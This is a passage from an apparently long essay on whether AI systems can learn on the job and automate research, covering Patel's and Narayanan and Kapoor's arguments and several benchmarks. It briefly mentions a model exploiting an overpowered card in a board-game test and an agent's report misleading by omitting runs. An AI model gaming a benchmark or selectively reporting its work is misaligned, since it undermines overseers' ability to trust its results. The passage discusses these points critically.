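Patel's best-known argument is that, after training, models do not improve with practice as an employee would. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help with essays (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He rated their work five out of ten and considered their failure to improve a larger problem. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, a model would start to make good suggestions, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned.

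He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. No beginner could play well just from reading the notes, however good they became. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he still held that, for many jobs, notes could not replace learning that updates a model's weights.

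The comparison is too strong for skills people can put into words, as the models' success on Epoch AI's board-game test using only notes and summaries suggests. It is more convincing for taste, physical skill, and the many small workplace habits that nobody writes down.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that Patel had described a systems problem rather than a learning problem. If a model had well-organized access to his past work and its results, it could rely on in-context learning, which might feel like rapid adaptation by 2027. In a reply printed below Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and thinks both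 are shrinking.

Patel has considered the first objection, asking whether six months of work could fit into a model's context, the material it can draw on in one session. The difficulty is memory. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so an hour of video, at about a million tokens, would take up 320 gigabytes. Training, by contrast, stores an average of only 0.075 bits per token in the weights. Newer designs compress the context, but he thinks a lasting solution has to move what the model learns into the weights, as the brain seems to do.

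One possible method is on-policy self-distillation. A model works through a long session and gets better at the task. Training then adjusts the original weights until the model makes the same predictions without the session in its context. The model must have learned the right things during the session, but the method doesn't need an automatic checker. If it works at scale, current systems could gain the missing ability without being replaced.

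Opinion in the industry is divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the problem is important, while Amodei was more optimistic about solving it. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and that it could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. Neither date has arrived. As he argued more broadly, models still do not improve lastingly through use.

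Patel's view of the consequences has changed far more. He had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason was that models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems each with a million-dollar reward, without showing that they could ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research depends even less on new theory than mathematics does, so systems that learn inefficiently could automate it and then find a better way to learn.

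Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor. He also said that people master new video games much faster than models do, though Astra's results contradict this for small puzzle games. Cindy Wu objected that his argument skips the hardest part of AI research, turning vague aims into measures that a model cannot cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters a new game.

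## The view that research will be automated slowly

Some people expect research to take decades to automate, even though they don't think current systems lack any particular ingredient. Researchers have to judge which questions matter, run experiments, draw on know-how nobody has written down, and work within laboratories, companies and regulations. AI could master many of these tasks while research as a whole changed slowly.

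The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use an application. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing work. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gave an AI code editor as an example of an application, and people who make simple apps with AI as examples of early adopters. Each stage has its own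 limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

The main precedent for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics, according to an analysis by Paul David. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers, which they could learn to do only by trying. A research institute might likewise gain little from capable agents until it has changed who chooses the questions, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

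Narayanan and Kapoor accept that Sutton's bitter lesson applies to methods but deny that it applies to products. A social media feed runs on general learning methods, but the software around them can be on the order of a million lines of code. Coding agents have since made such code much quicker to write, which weakens the example.

Unreliability is a more persistent obstacle. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan considers an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark. It might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. His team therefore measured how consistently agents perform, how well they handle small changes, whether they can tell if they succeeded,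 and how much damage their failures do. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The measurements predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether reliability has begun to catch up in the latest models.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks make AI look closer to replacing professionals than it is, because the easiest tasks to score tend to be the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam takers, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the ability to practise it. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to score because good lawyers may disagree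 about strategy. In research, too, a program can check whether an agent has reproduced a paper's results, but there is no set of correct answers for scoring its choice of what to investigate next.

Forecasts can have the same bias. Forecasters need questions with unambiguous outcomes, so a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus used exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A correct forecast about those exams would be little help in predicting when AI could run a laboratory.

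This is a good reason to distrust exam scores, but the Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because it uses real freelance projects. The best reported score on it is still far below models' exam scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but its rise shows that models are improving at real work as well as artificial tasks.

### Tacit knowledge and slow feedback

Much of the knowledge in an organization is tacit, meaning that people use it but haven't written it down. An experienced researcher may know which instrument gives odd readings on humid days, or which surprising results are usually bugs. A model can't learn this from published papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to learn such things through use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each organization. Privacy concerns and regulation may stop it from carrying what it learns in one hospital or company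 to another.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) proposes paying enough people to let AI companies record them at work, then adding the recordings to the next training run. This could work well for teaching AI skills that are visible in what people do. It would work less well for judgement, because a recording of a scientist abandoning an experiment may not reveal the reason. The scientist could explain it aloud, but people often can't fully explain their own hunches.

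Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, so an AI system can't learn it from records and has to get feedback from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. It could play as fast as its chips allowed, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because crashes are dangerous and developers could expand testing only gradually.

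Research on people, like developing self-driving cars, requires real-world trials that can't be run as quickly or freely as games of chess. Societies limit how many experiments anyone may run with new drugs or economic policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such limits. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Better AI might pick more promising drugs to test, but a trial that requires five years of follow-up would still take at least that long.

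Feedback from real use also reveals mistakes that tests on stored data miss. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly learned to detect that doctors were treating sepsis. A capable AI agent reviewing the inputs might have noticed this, so better AI could replace some slow tests, but it would still need other slow tests to find out whether patients benefit.

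### The next bottleneck

Automating one step of a process often leaves another step limiting its speed. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work to begin with, so even doing it instantly would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, growing.

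In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in their newsletter that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't disclosed how much effort went into writing it. People had therefore made at least some of the decisions, though the agents may have done the coding. The critics accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

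Narayanan expects AI research to shift in the same direction, with less effort going into building systems and more into evaluating them. In science generally, he expects new jobs for people who work out what can be learned from an AI's solution. He regards human understanding as part of the purpose of science, so he considers research incomplete if nobody understands its answer, though this may not matter to someone who only wants a practical result, such as a working battery.

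If the number of new results grows quickly, researchers' limited attention could also become a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Agents that write papers could make this worse. It would be less of a problem for a company that tests ideas automatically, because an idea wouldn't need a famous supporter to be tested.

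Some bottlenecks may be invisible until others are gone. In their 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that few people saw the importance of high-quality practice environments for reinforcement learning before these proved useful, or of power supplies before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. They don't claim to know how hard the remaining bottlenecks will be to remove. They expect dramatic returns from better AI if these are easy to remove, but if many are hard, the slowest step will limit progress.

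This argument generalizes from past bottlenecks, just as optimists infer that the next barrier will fall because earlier ones did. Past bottlenecks are a reason to expect more of them, but they don't show how long the next one will last. In both of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, companies spent heavily on the problem once they had recognized it, and AI continued to advance.

### Unable, or able but slow to matter

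People who expect slow automation may mean that it will be a long time before AI can do research, or that AI will take a long time to have much effect even once it can. Narayanan makes both claims, and they need different evidence.

He thinks AI creativity is still a long way off. Nobody has a clear test for creativity, so developers can't train for it as they train for correct proofs. He also suggests that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, so they may return the next day better able to solve it, and that current systems can't do this. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing. The evidence on open-ended research is limited so far, but it supports his view. In one test, agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts.

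Narayanan's claim about slow effects doesn't depend on any of this. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people make them reliable, connect them to other systems and change the rules that prevent their use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor wrote that they would expect gradual effects even if abilities kept advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. AI's proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 are therefore evidence against a broad claim that AI can't do original research, but they provide little evidence about how fast hospitals will change.

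The claim that AI's effects will be slow is hard to test with news about AI's abilities. Data on use would be a better test, but people disagree about what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old.

According to theahura, the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, it could also do much of the work of adoption, such as building products and redesigning workflows. But legislators would still have to change laws, and patients would have to agree to take part in trials.

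### How far the argument applies to AI research

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe arise mostly as a technology spreads from its developer to the rest of the economy. In AI research, the company that invents a method can also be its first user, without having to find a buyer or wait for a hospital to approve the product. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait suggests that the company normally puts new models to work on its own research sooner. Narayanan himself says that software engineers have adopted coding agents particularly quickly.

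The other speed limits are also weaker in AI research. Most AI experiments are programs running in a data centre, with no patients or road users to protect. Much of the staff's know-how is partly recorded in code, experiment logs and messages that the company already holds. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so it does not rule out fast AI research.

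Limited computing power and the need for judgement could still slow AI research. A large training run is expensive, so a company can't try every idea at full scale. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring quick progress where a program can measure success, such as in making models cheaper to run, but they don't expect this to lead to explosive progress overall. If they are wrong, the comparison with electricity becomes much less useful, because AI would be helping to transform itself, whereas cars, as the journalist Derek Thompson points out, changed the world without turning themselves into something else.

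Simulation could speed up other fields by making them more like chess. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. But a simulator depends on measurements of the real thing, so it can replace only some experiments. Their argument is therefore strongest for clinical medicine, much weaker for AI research, and weakest for mathematics, where a formal proof needs no trial or regulator's approval.

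### What the authors have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to rapid progress. In December 2024 they wrote that reinforcement learning seemed to be running into limits like those it had met before, when an earlier wave of excitement ended because its successes with games didn't carry over to other fields. They underestimated reinforcement learning, although its clearest successes since then are still on tasks whose results can be checked.

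Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed most. In the September 2025 guide, they described the field as nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling AI researchers that it was "achievable in the lab" and that his framework would hold unless there was a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He has conceded less than it may seem, because he uses the term for anything from an automatic search for small design improvements to a replacement for the world's AI research community.

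In November 2026 he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit called STABL to study such bottlenecks. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. They treat bottlenecks as problems to work on, and think that someone who points out that clinical trials are slow should also ask how to make them faster.

Other people who expect slower automation also take the fast scenario seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil still sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will leave AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%.

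## Can current systems learn something new?

Much of the disagreement between these views is about learning. Patel's main objection would no longer apply to a system that picked up new skills from experience, and such a system could also acquire the unwritten know-how that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on. In tests from 2026, leading models learned a good deal within one session. To carry what they learn into later sessions, they depend on notes or saved transcripts, and only the newest models use notes well.

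### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games test learning within a session. They come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, they can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, and the grid changes only after they act.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and green never means "go". They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. To check that two games differed, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. They judged the games too similar if that program was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games and tests commercial models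 on 55 private ones, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needed:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1%. A model that takes 20 actions gets 25%, so even moderate inefficiency loses most of the credit. In official runs, ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times the human number of actions. A level finished at that limit would score only 4%, so stopping early makes little difference to the score. Later levels also count for more, and in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first.

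The "human actions" in the formula originally came from the second-best player on each level, which made luck too important. In one game, an early choice could rule out the shortest route however well the player did afterwards, so a single lucky run could set the standard for everyone. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the switch to the median player. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, far too little to explain what happened later in the year.

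ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two participants beat each one. Of the 342 attempts in its records for the public games, only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. A model that scores close to 100% has therefore done better than a typical person would.

### What GPT-6 Astra remembered

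In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where only its notes carried over from one move to the next. If Astra used its hidden reasoning to work out what a lever does but did not write down the answer, it had to work it out again. Astra scored 99.9% in the scaffold that preserved its reasoning and the conversation, and OpenAI quoted this higher figure at the launch.

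Preserving Astra's state improved its score more than raising its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the scaffold that preserved its state, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard scaffold. With effort set to "none", there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the conversation. ARC Prize found that on games Astra solved in both scaffolds, the runs with preserved state used about half as many tokens. Astra could evidently work out the rules in either scaffold, but in the standard one it kept losing its conclusions.

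ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard scaffold, because it gives all models the same conditions. But a person playing the same game doesn't forget, after each move, everything they didn't write down. The scaffold that preserves reasoning is arguably the fairer comparison with people, and it contains no hints about the games. Some earlier scaffolds did. One, built by researchers who knew a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

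Astra's compact notes help explain its efficiency. A line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms, and other lines recorded which cell operated which control. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when the scaffold preserved its reasoning, but this result may not hold for the standard scaffold.

ARC Prize accepts that Astra can build a causal model of an unfamiliar game and use it to reach a goal nobody stated. But it said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still considers the games too closed to do so. Astra's best run averaged about $340 per game over the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

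### The claim that models only match patterns

These results superseded an older dispute over how well models reason. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Models did worse on the altered versions, and adding one irrelevant clause lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the other puzzles had no solution.

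In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize argued that pre-trained models without a reasoning stage can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, but that reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, can adapt to tasks somewhat further from that data. At least some language models now do more than match stored patterns. Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture without a proof in its training data to copy, and Astra beat private games whose rules it had to discover.

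The weaker claim that a task may look new to its designers but be familiar to the model is still plausible. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older ARC grid puzzles, the prompt contained only numbers, with no explanation that they stood for colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses, so it must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. A model that has also practised on enough computer-generated puzzles of the same kind has little left to work out during the test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ARC-AGI-3-style games Astra practised on.

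### Learning over a working day

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, covers much longer work. Its 134 tasks include reconstructing a physics result from raw measurements, rewriting large programs, building formal proofs and writing professional reports. The recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task. An agent gets at least 12 hours, during which it can run its own tests freely and submit work to a hidden grader, which returns scores or comments.

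An agent's best score will rise over 12 hours even if it learns nothing, because more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. To separate learning from luck, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the restarts 36.1. Some of that difference may not be learning in the usual sense, since a restart also throws away half-finished work, which would lower the score even if the agent remembered everything it had learned.

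A run on gravitational waves shows more clearly how an agent uses feedback. A GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of these waves, and it submitted 224 versions over 12 hours. Only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. When general changes to the signal processing stopped helping, the grader's separate scores showed that the weakest part was the estimate of how the two colliding objects had moved. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 within an hour. It then left the working solution alone and fixed the remaining errors. A sensible person would debug an analysis the same way, but scientists seldom get feedback that identifies which part is wrong.

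Averaged over all the tasks, progress follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent working, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers derive the formula from a simple model of a task as many linked parts, where solving one makes related ones easier. If x is the share already solved, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). It is slow at first because there is little to build on, and at the end because little remains. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the time needed, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. The formula fits extremely well, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the fit does little to confirm this explanation.

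The curve flattens early, with Opus 4.8 averaging 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A ceiling of 54, a t_mid of 0.84 hours and a β of 1.1 reproduce those scores closely, and with these values another 12 hours would add only about 1.4 points. A person who starts a demanding job, by contrast, usually keeps improving for months. The ceiling applies to one model under one set of conditions, so a better model could have a higher one.

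Newer models improve faster. On 18 tasks where all the models made similarly poor first attempts, the researchers measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain was roughly eight times larger for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, than for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The researchers estimate that the gain has doubled about every three months. But similar first attempts don't show that the models started with the same knowledge. A model that knows more statistics may fail at first because it misread the task, then recover faster once it understands how its work is graded.

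The researchers also varied how much material Opus 4.8 could hold in its context. With room for a million tokens instead of 200,000, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could save any information to files, so written records did not fully make up for the smaller context.

### Practice at a board game

EBR-bench, the test built on the card game Earthborne Rangers, measures how well agents use their notes and summaries from earlier playthroughs. A player can complete up to 21 objectives in one playthrough. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, did no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start.

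Their tactics show why. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and never got much better at avoiding damage. They also kept choosing similar decks, although most playthroughs were for practice and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. When Epoch gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only two to three and a half more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

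In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to an October update by Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen summarized on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Finding the trick was an achievement, since the best human participant had relied on it too and earlier models had played the card without discovering its full potential. But it was little evidence of the other skills the game requires, so Epoch AI banned the card and now tests new models without it.

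A high score may also reflect what a model could do before it started practising. Epoch therefore calculates a learning score by taking a model's better result from the last two of ten playthroughs and subtracting its better result from a separate run, in which it gets only two playthroughs and has to score right away. In July, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

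The gains have since grown. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that models cannot learn across sessions, and it reverses Epoch's own finding from a few months earlier.

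The comparison with people is rough, because the human group was small and Epoch had to measure people's learning differently, by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. The participants knew the early playthroughs would not count, so they may not have tried as hard in those, although the records of their play showed no sign of this. If they did hold back, their measured gains overstate how much they learned, and the models are even closer to people than these results show.

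It is also unclear how far the improvement would go. Epoch stopped running 18-playthrough tests because the extra practice had little effect on the models available at the time. In July, an outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch refused because keeping useful notes is part of what it wants to measure, and it has observed that more capable models take better notes.

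### What experience adds

A single game could suit note-taking unusually well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning in six fields, including software, disease forecasting, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores more if it uses fewer. An agent that has learned the database's quirks should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it knows is out of date.

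The benchmark, known as CL-Bench, compares each system with itself. Every system answers each question twice, once with its earlier experience and once without:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Dividing by the possible improvement keeps a strong model from looking like a poor learner just because it had less room to improve.

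The largest gain, 25.4%, came from the simplest method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the full record of its earlier work in its context. When the same model had to keep notes instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% by keeping the full record, but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that updates a playbook of lessons after every problem. ACE also cost the most to run.

However, plain context was not always better. Mem0, a system that extracts short memories and looks up the most relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, the same as plain context within the margin of error. The results do show that memory software can easily lose or distort useful information. Asawa and colleagues saw systems stick to early wrong conclusions despite feedback and draw general rules from coincidences. They also found that the best system learned little in three of the six fields, including the comparison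 of medical studies, where it seemed to follow misleading correlations.

Any method that condenses experience discards some information before it is clear what will matter later. Agent Workflow Memory, one of the methods tested in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), builds reusable procedures only from successful attempts, so it keeps nothing from failures. Keeping a complete transcript avoids that problem, but the transcript eventually exceeds the model's context window.

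An agent's answers can improve with practice for reasons other than what it observed. In *AstronautBench* (2026), an agent explores a simulated world over eight episodes, keeping only its knowledge from one to the next. After each episode, it answers the same questions and must cite evidence from its own records. The number of correct answers increased faster than the number of answers supported by the cited evidence, so some of the improvement may have come from guesses or from knowledge the model already had.

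CL-Bench tested models from the first half of 2026. Later progress on Earthborne Rangers suggests that newer models would score higher, but no one has run them on the benchmark yet, so it is unknown whether their better note-taking also helps when the lessons are harder to put into words.

### Changing the weights

None of these methods changes the model's weights, and Asawa and colleagues did not evaluate any that do. Test-time training, which does change the weights, has been used on the older ARC puzzles. The system briefly trains on the few examples in each puzzle before answering. This method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 ARC Prize competition. Four years earlier, the winning system had scored about 20% by searching through hand-written operations. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA won on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using a small model of 4 billion weights, test-time training and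 computer-generated practice puzzles. These systems learn quickly, but they typically discard the changes after each puzzle.

Keeping the changes can make a model forget what it already knew. In a 2025 experiment, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts by training all its weights on them, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell by 89%. They then changed only a few weights in a special memory layer, choosing those that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the other test fell by only 11%, which supports Sutton's view that forgetting is curable. But a video editor's sense of which clip will work is harder to turn into training examples than a fact is, and nobody has shown that a leading model can absorb months of such work into its weights without damaging its other abilities.

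### A test that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would put an agent and several newly hired people into the same unfamiliar job for several months. It would need more than one workplace, each with habits and problems that no training data could contain. The agent could keep notes, as people do, but its developer could not train it on similar tasks during the experiment. Every few weeks, researchers would give new tasks to the people, the agent, and a fresh copy of the agent with no experience of the job. The difference in performance between the agent and the fresh copy would show how much the agent had learned. Later, the researchers would move the people and the agent to a related job to test whether the first job made the second easier to learn.

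If the agent improved as much as the people did over those months and also learned the second job faster, Patel would be wrong that notes cannot replace lasting learning. If it levelled off within days while the people kept improving, he would be right, even if the agent had outperformed everyone in the first week.

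## What conducting research without human direction requires

A system that learned on the job as well as a new employee would still have to find a question worth asking, notice when its own experiment had given a misleading result, and decide when to give up before it could do research on its own. Most tests cover only part of this process, so it matters which parts the model did and which people had already done.

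Researchers describe the stages of research differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes a six-stage pipeline that starts with a literature search. The eight AI researchers and engineers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) described something closer to a loop, in which results lead to new hypotheses.

### An invented project

To conduct research without human direction, an AI agent must choose problems well, which means estimating how useful an answer would be before anyone has it. Suppose an AI company gives an agent enough computing power for 40 small training runs and asks it to find something that would improve the next model. The agent could try to raise a mathematics score slightly and measure the result by the evening. Instead, it chooses to investigate why the newest model has become worse at obscure facts, such as who designed a particular small-town bridge,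 because the cause could harm every later model and small runs could reveal it. An agent that can't judge which answers would be useful tends to pick whatever is easy to score, and the failure may show only months later, when nobody uses the result.

Next, the agent studies published papers and the company's own records. It has to judge which findings to trust and whether they apply to its case. If it does this badly, it repeats an old experiment or cites a paper that doesn't support its claim. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, leaves thorough knowledge of related work to the human researcher. In the example, the agent learns that the company changed its training text in two ways, by deleting duplicate documents and by switching to a new program for cleaning up web pages.

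The agent suspects that removing duplicate pages caused the problem. A fact that used to appear in five copies of a page now appears once, which may not be enough for the model to learn it. A useful hypothesis makes a prediction that competing hypotheses don't. If the agent is right, restoring the duplicates should help with facts from pages that had copies, but not with facts from pages that never had any. An agent that is weak at forming hypotheses offers explanations that would fit any result.

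To test the idea, the agent plans to train ten small models with the duplicates and ten without. Both groups must get equal amounts of text, and nothing else may differ between them. Each group needs several models because two runs with the same settings rarely score exactly the same. Before training, the agent also writes down what result would count against its hypothesis. If the design is poor, a rival explanation will fit the result just as well.

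Then the agent has to write the code, start the runs and watch them. It makes an error that is harder to notice than a crash because it doesn't stop the runs. The agent takes the text with duplicates from an old archive, which the company had prepared with the old cleaning program, so the two groups now differ in how the text was cleaned as well as in whether it contains duplicates.

The models trained with duplicates answer 31% of questions about obscure facts correctly, compared with 24% for the others. The agent checks its prediction, where a careless one would announce success, and finds that the gain is just as large for facts from pages that never had copies. It then traces this anomaly to the archive. Owen's interviewees considered this kind of analysis one of the harder parts of their work to automate, because it requires deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations and high reliability.

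The agent trains ten more models with duplicates, this time using the new cleaning program, and they score only 25%. The one-point gain is smaller than the usual difference between identical runs. The agent has used three quarters of its budget on an idea it now has to drop. It then examines the cleaning program, discovers that the program deletes tables, and uses the last ten runs to show that restoring the tables raises the score to 30%. *The Agentic Researcher* warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when its plan lacks detail. An agent can also abandon a good idea after one faulty test.

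An honest report would include the failed hypothesis, the mix-up with the archive and the fact that nobody has tried the fix on a large model. A report could mislead even if every sentence in it were true, for example by mentioning only the last ten runs. Other people discover such failures when they find runs that the report left out or can't reproduce the result.

In its next project, even on a different subject, the agent should check how the company prepared each dataset before comparing two of them. If it repeats the mistake, it hasn't learned from it, even if the lesson is in its notes.

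### The tasks in AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a much finer breakdown for AI research. Its six categories are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running models and hardware, analysing results, and communicating. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who drew up the list, split these into more than sixty tasks. They divided a task further if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. Because people disagree about tasks that need research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, they also tried to define these more precisely.

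They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The last column of this table applies their scale to the comparison of training texts in the example.

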